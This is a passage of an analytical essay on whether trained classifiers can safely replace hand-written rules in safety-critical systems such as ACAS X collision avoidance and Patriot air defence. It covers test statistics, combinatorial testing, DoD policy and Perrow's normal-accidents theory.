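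In a small invented example, height differences come in whole steps, and being at the same height when no time is left carries a penalty of 1. Without an advisory, the aircraft keeps its relative height with probability 0.8 and drifts one step up or down with probability 0.1 each. A "climb" advisory carries a penalty of 0.01 per time step and raises the aircraft by one step with probability 0.8, by two with probability 0.1 and not at all with probability 0.1. A "descend" advisory has the same penalty and probabilities but lowers the aircraft.

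With one time step left and both aircraft at the same height, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.8. Climbing costs 0.01 for the advisory plus a 0.1 chance of a near collision, or 0.11 in all. The program stores "climb, 0.11" for that state and does the same for the other heights. With two time steps left, it reuses those stored values, so climbing from the same height costs 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.029. Continuing in this way gives:

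| Time steps left | Same height | One step above | Two steps above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | climb, 0.110 | climb, 0.010 | no alert, 0.000 |
| 2 | climb, 0.029 | climb, 0.011 | no alert, 0.001 |
| 3 | climb, 0.022 | no alert, 0.012 | no alert, 0.002 |
| 4 | no alert, 0.020 | no alert, 0.012 | no alert, 0.003 |

At the same height, descending would be just as good as climbing. With four time steps left, the best choice is to wait even at the same height, though nobody wrote a rule saying so. The aircraft may drift apart, and there is still time to act if they don't. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of ACAS X when two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, and say it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

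The full problem has more possible trajectories than the universe has particles, but the program doesn't have to list them, because the value stored for each state already accounts for everything that could follow. In 2012 the calculation took about 10 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. To update the system, engineers generate a new table and load it onto the aircraft without changing any code.

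Every second in flight, the software estimates which states the aircraft might be in. For each action, it averages the stored costs over those states, weighted by their probability, and selects the action with the lowest average. In one of Castle's examples, the cost was 0.8 for not alerting and 0.1 for levelling off, so the software advised levelling off. Some hand-written logic remains around the table, including the fixed heights below which ACAS X issues no advisories. Rorie and Sadler (2026) discussed these heights with pilots in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*.

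This approach makes the assumptions easier to read but the logic harder to follow. In 2010 Kochenderfer and colleagues conceded that an engineer might not be able to understand the optimised logic directly, so the safety community would need to trust the method that produced it. A reviewer can question the penalty assigned to an alert or the assumed delay before a pilot responds, but can't read through millions of table entries to find a bad one.

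### ACAS X against TCAS in simulation

In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X was safer overall than TCAS. Engineers measure the safety of such systems by a risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, a reduction of about 46 per cent. ACAS X also issued 40 per cent fewer alerts.

But it issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. The designers had left these approaches out of the model because they involve little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. Frequent alerts had already led some operators to turn off TCAS advisories during such approaches. As one remedy, Kochenderfer and colleagues were studying a separate table for particular procedures, which looks a lot like an exception, though a computer would generate its contents.

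The designers also kept much of the TCAS developers' working routine. Over six rounds of simulation, experts reviewed the results and asked for changes, and engineers adjusted the logic and ran the tests again. But a change to the model or the costs now carries through the whole table automatically, so nobody has to trace its effects through hundreds of rules, although somebody still has to notice if one of those effects is bad.

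EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, independently compared ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, with TCAS 7.1, which already had the Überlingen correction. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit of ACAS Xa was between 16 and 24 per cent when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47 per cent when one pilot did not. The benefit was therefore largest in the kind of encounter that had defeated the old rules, even though programmers had since patched them. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories.

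ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in a few areas. It was slightly less effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision avoidance systems. It also issued advisories in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS, though EUROCONTROL found that this did not reduce safety because the aircraft in the additional encounters without advisories were converging very slowly. The first result is a warning for air defence, where a new classifier could reduce total errors but make them more common for one type of aircraft or one approach route. Its designers would have to look for this deliberately.

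### Compressing the drone version

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The table for turns covers seven variables: the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory. It stores a score for each of five possible actions at 120 million combinations of these variables, or 600 million numbers in all. These take up over 2 GB, even after engineers thinned the original table by a factor of 180. To fit on older certified aircraft computers, the table had to be smaller than about 120 MB.

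Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network on the table to reproduce its scores. This learned component takes the seven variables as inputs and produces the five scores. It has about 600,000 weights and takes up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the space the table needs.

The best and second-best actions often have similar scores, so a small error in a score can change the advice. With the usual measure of error, the network's turn matched the table's only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best action look worse or another action look better, which raised the match to between 90 and 94 per cent. Across all states, including the many that need no turn, the network's advice differed from the table's about 2 per cent of the time.

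The researchers also tried decision trees, which are if-then rules that a computer fits to data. Trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table more than 6 per cent of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that a network can represent a complicated decision more compactly than rules can, although a person writing the rules might have organised them differently.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. But it took 50 times as long to run. Constant running time, one of the benefits on Karpathy's list, can still be too long for a system that may have to deal with 30 other aircraft every second. So the team replaced the large network with 45 small ones, each covering one combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. They tested these on 10 million encounters against an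 updated table:

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Chance of a reversed advisory | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 2.7% | 1.00 |
| First set of small networks | 1.85 | 4.8% | 0.97 |
| After removing a penalty from the training data | 1.56 | 4.4% | 0.97 |
| After also training with in-flight adjustments | 1.45 | 3.1% | 0.97 |

The first set of networks was about 25 per cent worse than the table on near collisions. One cause was a penalty in the table for declaring an encounter over while the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty began abruptly, and networks are poor at reproducing sudden changes, so the errors spread to other situations. The team removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with a written formula.

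The other cause was the special error measure that had made the advice more accurate, because it had also widened the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions. ACAS Xu adjusts its scores in flight using additional penalties set by its designers, and these adjustments were now often too small to change which action the system chose. The team had to retrain the networks to account for the adjustments.

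One fix had therefore interfered with another part of the system, much as in TCAS. When the team tried to speed up the large network by deleting its weakest connections, the advice also changed in scattered places across the range of encounters. So training doesn't prevent a change from having side effects elsewhere. Because the team could train a new set of networks in a day, training can make those side effects quicker to deal with, but only if the tests reveal them.

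The final networks were about as safe as the table. They had about 21 fewer near collisions in 10 million encounters, too small a difference to count as a clear improvement, and they reversed their advice more often. Where the networks did better, they did so partly because their output varies smoothly between the table's entries, while the table uses the nearest entry. Simulation can't cover every possible encounter, so Julian and colleagues suggested mathematical proof as a further check.

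### From collision avoidance to track classification

The team trained the compressed networks on a table that gave an answer for each of the 120 million combinations, and could count every case where a network's answer differed from the table's. Nobody has such a table for radar tracks, and the cases that matter most, such as a friendly jet with a dead transponder or a ghost track, may hardly appear in any collection of examples.

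ACAS X also relies on an explicit model of a well-understood problem. The problem has a handful of numerical inputs, aircraft move in predictable ways, and the developers could replay more than 100,000 recorded encounters. There is no comparable model of how an enemy will use its missiles, and an enemy who learned what such a model assumed could behave differently.

Collision avoidance also depends on cooperation. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, notes that TCAS gives no protection against aircraft without working transponders. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder and TCAS were off collided with an airliner over Brazil, and neither crew received a warning. A better table would not have prevented the collision, just as a better classifier could not have fixed the Tornado's IFF.

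The biggest difference from air defence is that ACAS X doesn't have to decide whether another aircraft is hostile, because it tries to avoid them all. A false alarm from ACAS X usually means an unnecessary climb or descent, whereas a false alarm in air defence can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. If ACAS X misses a threat, the pilots or a controller may still see it.

The method used to design ACAS X might have helped with one of Patriot's problems. The chance of meeting an anti-radiation missile would be a number in the model, so staff could have lowered it for Iraq and generated new logic within minutes, without rewriting the criteria by hand. But someone would still have had to think of changing that number, as with the settings Patriot already had.

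### How far ACAS X is in service

Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, but it is unclear how many airliners carry it. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020. In September 2023 Maggard reported that the FAA had granted no certifications under that standard and that nobody had applied for one, although US operating rules already allowed airlines to use the system. FlightGlobal reports that the European Union has allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS 7.1 since 10 March 2025 but does not require it.

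In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (May 2026), Bianco says that the system has been operating on commercial aircraft for years, but names no airline, aircraft type or certified unit. This claim is hard to reconcile with the FAA's position in 2023. A bill in the US House of Representatives also suggests that adoption was at an early stage. It would require airliners to switch from TCAS to ACAS Xa by the end of 2031, or 2033 if new standards required upgrades, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's March 2026 summary, *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act*. The bill would also have a committee examine how long certification would take and whether the necessary parts would be available.

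The bill followed a collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that House and Senate lawmakers agreed in November 2026 to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. They were still negotiating the parts of the bill that concern military aircraft.

FAA standards that took effect in February 2026 include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, the drone version, according to Unmanned Airspace. It is less clear whether ACAS X uses neural networks on board. Bianco says that current versions use them to compress the tables, but FlightGlobal describes ACAS Xa as using a numerical look-up table. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified, safety-critical aircraft electronics "unprecedented".

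## The case that testing cannot rule out rare failures

The objection to learned components is that nobody can review a large network by reading it, so confidence in it depends on tests, and no practical number of tests can show that a very rare error won't happen. A critic can make this objection while accepting that a trained function may be smaller and more accurate than the rules it replaces.

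Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that engineers can't deal with a network's mistakes in the usual way. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no faulty line of code to find and correct. One mistake also doesn't show that the network is defective, because a classifier that is wrong once in 10,000 cases may be good enough. Wiesbrock concludes that only statistics from many test cases can show whether a network is defective.

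### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a classifier has the same small probability p of labelling a friendly aircraft a missile each time it sees one, and that the tests are independent. The chance of getting through n tests without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p they can't rule out is the one for which

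(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so setting it to 0.05 makes np equal to the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many clean tests.

The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft during the 2003 campaign. If there were 2 million such observations, and the Army wanted a classifier that averaged fewer than one false engagement in every ten campaigns of that size, the error rate would have to be below 0.1 / 2,000,000, or 5 in 100 million. Setting 3/n equal to that rate shows that the Army would need 60 million tests without a failure to support the claim.

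The 2 million is only an assumption, but a different number wouldn't make the task easier, because the Army would still need 30 campaigns' worth of observations without an error. At 2 million observations per campaign, that is 60 million. If the Army counted the 41,000 coalition sorties instead, it would need about 1.2 million sorties.

In practice, 60 million tests might not be enough, because a single error would raise the requirement to about 95 million. If the developers then retrained the classifier to remove the error, they would have a new function and would need to start testing again from zero. Even a classifier with a tenth of the permitted error rate would have about a one in four chance of making a mistake somewhere in 60 million tests. Wiesbrock gives a formula for how many tests are needed to make it unlikely that testers will either pass a bad system or reject a good one. To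 limit the chance of each wrong verdict to 5 per cent for a classifier with half the permitted error rate, testers would need about 630 million tests.

The formula also holds only if the tests are independent. A radar observes the same jet many times a minute, and consecutive observations look very similar, so 60 million observations of a few thousand flights would be much weaker evidence than 60 million independent tests.

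### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the same problem at NASA's Langley Research Center for software such as flight controls. Their example is a system allowed to fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still leave the true rate very uncertain.

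Repairing faults as testing finds them can take impractically long to make a program reliable enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

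They also rejected redundancy as a solution. Separate teams can write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the very low failure rates that engineers calculate for such designs depend on the versions failing independently. Nobody can confirm that independence by experiment when failures are so rare. Several networks trained on the same examples would have the same problem, because they could all fail on the same inputs.

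### Fast tests and the simulator

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes K decisions an hour during a mission of t hours, and the mission may fail with probability P, then each decision may fail with a probability of about P / (K × t). If each test takes time R, the expected testing time before a failure appears is

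R × K × t / P

For one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, with a tenth of a second per test, they calculated the following times:

| Decisions the system makes | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They doubted that many real-time systems could benefit. Testers can't choose how often a flight control system makes decisions, and slower systems usually need longer for each one. Testing also requires checking whether each answer was right, which may take longer than producing it.

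The invented Patriot requirement is practical to test, though, largely because it is much looser. It allows 5 errors in 100 million observations, while the flight control example allows about 3 in a million billion inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 60 million tests would take 69 days on one computer or about 17 hours on 100. Even 630 million would take 100 computers only about a week. So if developers can test a track classifier in simulation, the number of tests is not the main obstacle.

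But then they have to trust the simulator. Suppose one real observation in a million is a ghost track of the kind that may have led to the loss of the F/A-18, and the classifier labels every such ghost a missile. If the simulator never produces ghosts, the classifier could pass all 60 million tests and still mislabel two ghosts as missiles in an average campaign. This worry is realistic because Patriot's manufacturer reportedly couldn't reproduce the ghosts for practice.

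Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that, for autonomous vehicles, running more simulations reduces the random error in an estimate but not the simulator's bias. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The testers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points. They can achieve this by improving the simulator, but not by doubling the number of simulations.

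That comparison works because near misses are common. If the error rate is a few in 100 million, a few hundred real trials will almost certainly contain no errors, so their results will match a bad simulator's predictions as well as a good one's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testers would also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its developers built it.

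### Hand-written code has the same problem

Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software. Their basic calculation treats a program as a black box, so the result is the same whether the program uses hand-written rules or learned weights. A rule set that has passed 60 million tests has no better statistical record than a network that has passed the same tests. Anyone who uses this calculation to argue against learned components therefore has to show that engineers can gain confidence in hand-written rules by means other than testing.

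One possible source is reading them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, offer a way to put a value on it. They study a classifier that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from what an assessor can justify believing before the test and assumes the worst about everything else.

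In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the classifier fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. The table applies their formula to the Patriot limit of 5 errors in 100 million, with different levels of confidence in that same belief:

| Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59 million |
| 80% | 31 million |
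| 90% | 15 million |
| 95% | none |

Prior confidence can thus replace many tests, but only if the assessor has good grounds for it. Salako and Muhammad mention independent verification, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems. Assessors can also gain confidence by reading hand-written rules, though this advantage shrinks as the rules multiply. Reading the invented four-condition rule is enough to establish that a valid IFF reply blocks the missile label, without a million tests. Reading adds much less confidence for TCAS, whose logic only a few people understood.

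Engineers can also use the structure of written code to choose tests. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that life-critical aviation software must be tested this way. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The four-condition missile rule needs five tests, one in which all the conditions hold and four in which only one condition fails, a different one each time.

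Code coverage is little help in testing a trained function. The small invented function runs the same two lines of arithmetic for every track, so a single test covers all of its code but shows almost nothing about whether its weights are right. Some testers measure how many of a network's neurons their inputs activate, but Kuhn says it isn't clear how closely this relates to accuracy.

### Faults that need only a few conditions

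The best evidence for a difference between written and trained logic comes from studies of how ordinary software fails. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each known failure. A failure that requires two or more conditions comes from an input interaction.

In every system studied, failures depended on only a few conditions. Among reports of medical device recalls, 109 gave enough detail to count the conditions, and testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of the faults. The most complicated fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six. Error reports from a large NASA data system followed a similar pattern. By 2023 Kuhn had added databases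 and network security software, and still no failure had involved more than six variables.

If that holds, testers don't need to try every combination of inputs. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but the six tests below are enough to include every combination of any two conditions. The letters stand for the conditions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
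|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11). Testers call such a table a **covering array**. It is so short because each test covers one combination for each of 45 pairs of conditions. Thirteen well-chosen tests are enough to cover every combination of any three conditions.

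The savings grow with the number of inputs. Kuhn and colleagues consider a system with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, or 10^20 combinations. They estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. Twenty thousand random tests without a failure would only show that the failure rate was below about 1 in 7,000. A covering array can find rarer failures because it includes combinations regardless of how common they are in use. If every fault depends on four inputs or fewer, and the tested values represent the untested ones, the array will trigger every fault, however rarely it would appear in service.

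A fault that needs ten conditions at once would seldom come to light, so lists of known failures may leave such faults out. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly addresses this by citing several studies in which tests of four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Kuhn and colleagues warn, however, that the method can't guarantee finding all defects and may work less well for real-time software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A radar track is a sequence, but the method could still suit a classifier that receives only the track's current speed, height and descent.

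Testers also need to know the correct output. A covering array would reveal the hypothetical typing error, in which a programmer entered 2 degrees instead of 20, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the flaw in Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. If a fast, descending object sent no IFF reply, the software would have followed its criteria and labelled it a missile, and a tester checking against those criteria would have recorded a pass.

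The 2003 shootdowns are poor evidence that testing can't find dangerous errors, because the Army's operational tests had already found the problem and the Army hadn't fully fixed it.

### Whether trained functions fail in the same way

Kuhn's 2023 presentation lists as an open question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only a few factors. There is reason to doubt that they do. A programmer's if-statement usually tests a few variables, so a mistake in it usually depends on those few, but a trained function can combine all its inputs to produce each output.

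Building a covering array is somewhat difficult even for the small invented function. To cover speed or descent, testers divide the values into ranges and assume that the software treats all values within a range alike. For a rule set, they can divide the values at the rules' thresholds, but the trained function has no fixed threshold for descent. With a score threshold of 0.5, a track at 5 kilometres with no valid IFF reply is labelled a missile starting at a descent of 30 degrees if its speed is 300 metres a second, but starting at about 23 degrees if its speed is 400.

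With four inputs, testers can use many narrow ranges. Images are much harder to test because each pixel is an input. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Changing six pixels by 0.01 each moves the sum by at most 0.0006, which makes no practical difference. Changing all 10,000 by the same amount, each in the harmful direction, moves the sum by 1, enough to raise a score from 0.40 to 0.64. Tests of six variables at a time would miss this fault because it involves thousands. Real networks are more complicated, but researchers have fooled them in a similar way. Wiesbrock mentions a network that mistook a picture of a panda for a gibbon.

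Such changes rarely happen by chance, so they matter most when an enemy is looking for them. For ordinary conditions, testers may be able to cover descriptions of the images instead of the pixels. Lanus and Freeman suggest using recorded facts such as season, time of day and terrain type in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*.

Lanus, Freeman and two NIST researchers studied networks that detect aircraft in satellite images. A network trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but one trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse on southern ones. According to Kuhn, the researchers compared the two collections by dividing each of 12 image features into three ranges and checking which pairs of values appeared in each collection. About 12 per cent of the pairs in the northern images never appeared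 in the southern ones, compared with 2 per cent in the other direction, so the smaller collection covered more of the combinations found in the other region.

The method therefore seems useful for finding gaps in training data, but it is much weaker as proof that no dangerous combination remains, because it covers only the features someone thought to record. Lanus and Freeman warn that leaving out an important feature can make the coverage figures misleading. They also note that early measures recorded only whether a combination appeared, although a network's learning depends on how often it appears. Two decades of failure data support the few-variables rule for hand-written software, but there is no comparable record for trained functions.

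### An enemy can change the inputs

All the statistical bounds assume that the tests resemble real use. Engineers call the situations a system meets, and their frequencies, its **operational profile**. Wiesbrock illustrates its importance with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent.

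For the same reason, the share of covering-array tests that a network passes does not estimate its accuracy in use. Rare combinations make up a much larger share of the array than of real use. Testers can still learn a lot from deliberately unrepresentative tests if they keep track of the proportions.

Suppose testers divide air traffic into 100 kinds of situation and can run 10,000 tests. Diving jets with dead transponders make up one observation in 10,000, and the classifier gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If the testers sample traffic at random, they will test about one such jet on average and have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing the error. If they run 100 tests of each kind, they are almost certain to see it. Random sampling works better when the dangerous situation is common, because it then tests that situation more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always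 better. They also warn that finding many faults may improve safety very little, citing a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

To estimate the overall error rate, testers multiply the error rate for each kind of situation by its share of real traffic and add the results. The diving jets contribute 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 errors per million observations. If battle damage and hurried flying raised their share to 1 in 500, they would contribute 100 errors per million. The old test results would then understate this danger by a factor of 20, even though the classifier had not changed.

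Staff could correct for that by recalculating with the new shares, if somebody measured them in time, but they could not do so for a kind of situation that the tests never included. Zhao and colleagues list new roads and roadworks as changes that already cause trouble for autonomous vehicles. In war, the changes can be faster and deliberate, because an enemy who learns which tracks confuse a classifier can produce more of them.

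ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require a minimum time for human decisions before autonomous attacks, gives a military example in an April 2026 paper. Project Maven, a US programme that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite images, had trained its image recognition on data from Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, American staff tried to use it to track refugees and found that it would not be useful. They had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

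ARI argues that such failures differ from those of older weapons because a network gives no warning when it leaves familiar conditions. But hand-written software can also fail when its surroundings change. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed when its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4 and a number conversion in the software went wrong. Patriot's automatic logic came from a system designed for the edge of space. An enemy who obtains a readable rule set can also see exactly which speed or angle to avoid. The clearest difference is that engineers could trace the Ariane failure to one conversion, while after a network fails they may only be able to collect new examples and test again.

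Even counting the errors can be difficult. Salako and Muhammad show that failure records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can make an assessor dangerously optimistic. They also point out that an intervention can change the events that would have shown whether it was necessary. Air defence has the same problem, because operators who destroy a target can no longer observe where it was going.

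### What US rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests, to provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. The department's summary of the policy says a weapon must have demonstrated its reliability "under realistic conditions". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the previous version said "ensure" and called the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since testing can't ensure that a rare failure won't happen. But the directive doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or how sure testers must be, so testers can't use it to decide whether a classifier needs 60,000 failure-free tests or 60 million.

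More detailed rules followed on 9 December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets general policy for operational testing, and the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued the same day, applies it to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including missile defence. The manual deals with several of the problems that statisticians raise:

- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see.
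- That set must represent real operations, and must also contain examples unlike the training data and allow for false or erroneous inputs.
- Testers must evaluate the trained model together with the rest of the system and its operators.
- Testing must continue after the system enters service.

The manual also lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers can use. It leaves each programme's requirements to define how well a model must perform. The independent test set may include synthetic data. This is probably unavoidable if a programme needs tens of millions of examples, but the result then depends on how realistic the synthetic data are.

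The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The Department of Defense plans to extend the manual to both when test procedures for them mature, but military use has already begun. ARI cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, and says that the Secretary of War has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

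CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what testers have to do, while guidebooks describe how to do it. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) that September. CNAS (2025) warned in March 2025 that technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to how well it works in operations.

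The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force. ARI treated it as current policy in April 2026, and that July *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update to those definitions.

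## The view that complexity lies in how a system is arranged

Charles Perrow traced the most baffling accidents to the links between parts, while supporters and critics of learned components both argue about the reliability of one part of a weapon.

Perrow didn't write about trained classifiers, but his theory can be extended to them. In that theory, the connections between parts and the amount of slack between them determine which failures can combine into a system accident. If engineers replace a rule set with a trained function that takes the same inputs, chooses from the same labels and runs at the same speed, they change neither the connections nor the slack. Interactive complexity therefore stays the same, even if the error rate changes.

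A false alarm described in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* illustrates the idea. NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, constantly sent a test message to other command posts to confirm that the line was open. The test message had the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero became a 2 and then other numbers, and some command posts received what looked like an attack warning. A more reliable chip would have made this rarer, but any chip that failed in the same way could still have caused a false warning. NORAD changed the format of the test message so that a failed chip could no longer turn it into an attack warning, and installed monitors that displayed what it was actually sending.

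### Better parts, same links

A classifier can improve while the links around it stay the same. Suppose, for example, that a friendly jet's transponder fails to answer on 1 flight in 100. A rule set mislabels 1 in 100 of these silent jets as missiles, but never mislabels a jet that answers. It therefore mislabels 1 flight in 10,000.

A silent transponder and a wrong label coincide once in 10,000 flights, because the classifier gives a wrong label only when the transponder is silent. An analyst who knew only the two overall rates might treat the failures as independent and expect them to coincide once in a million flights. That analyst would be counting the IFF reply as a second safeguard when the classifier has already used it.

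Now engineers install a trained function that takes the same inputs and makes half as many mistakes. The two failures then coincide half as often, once in 20,000 flights. But the analyst's estimate also halves, to once in 2 million, so it is still too low by a factor of 100. The Tornado's loss involved the same link, since the missing IFF reply was one of the criteria that led Patriot to classify the jet as a missile.

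Accuracy can still matter under the argument from Perrow, since fewer wrong labels should mean fewer accidents. But the argument implies that accuracy won't correct people's mistaken picture of how failures combine.

People can also misclassify aircraft without software contributing to the error. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of two US fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past once to inspect them. Perrow attributes the accident to many small mistakes combined with mismatches between the organisations involved.

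### Perrow's theory and autonomous weapons

John Borrie of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems at an October 2014 event on human control of weapons. Scharre (2016) developed a similar argument at length in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, and thanked Borrie for his comments. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets on its own. Scharre argues that accidents with complex, tightly coupled weapons may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period, however well militaries test them.

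Scharre presents the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. For the Tornado, he counts three independent failures: the wrong label, the missing IFF reply and the operator's acceptance of the label. He thinks the system could have coped with any two of them. But the missing reply contributed to the wrong label, so his count, like the analyst's estimate, treats connected failures as independent.

Scharre's main measure of risk is damage potential, the harm a system could do before an operator corrects it. That harm depends on the task, the surroundings and the delay between a failure and its correction. By this measure, a weapon with ten readable rules and no supervision can be more dangerous than one that has a huge neural network but whose operator approves every shot. Scharre credits human operators with preventing the individual Patriot errors from turning into mass fratricide.

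UNIDIR's 2016 paper warns that learned systems could contain hidden interactions, and says that they "tend to be tightly coupled" because many of them rely on a single opaque network. That seems to confuse Perrow's two terms, complexity and coupling. Opacity can make a system harder to understand, but tight coupling means a lack of slack. A mandatory ten-second wait before firing, for example, gives a crew the same slack whichever classifier produced the label.

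The paper also discusses the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anyone else's work. Automation usually changes what the remaining people have to do, and can make it harder. This is less of a concern when one program replaces another, because the classification was already automatic, unless commanders respond to a better classifier by cutting the crew or allowing less time for checks.

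### Links or understanding?

Perrow described interactive complexity in more than one way. *Normal Accidents*, in a passage quoted by *When Accidents Are Normal*, defines it by interactions between components "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". On this **structural reading**, complexity depends on which components can affect which others. An engineer could identify it from a complete diagram of the system, and a new classifier with the same connections would not change it.

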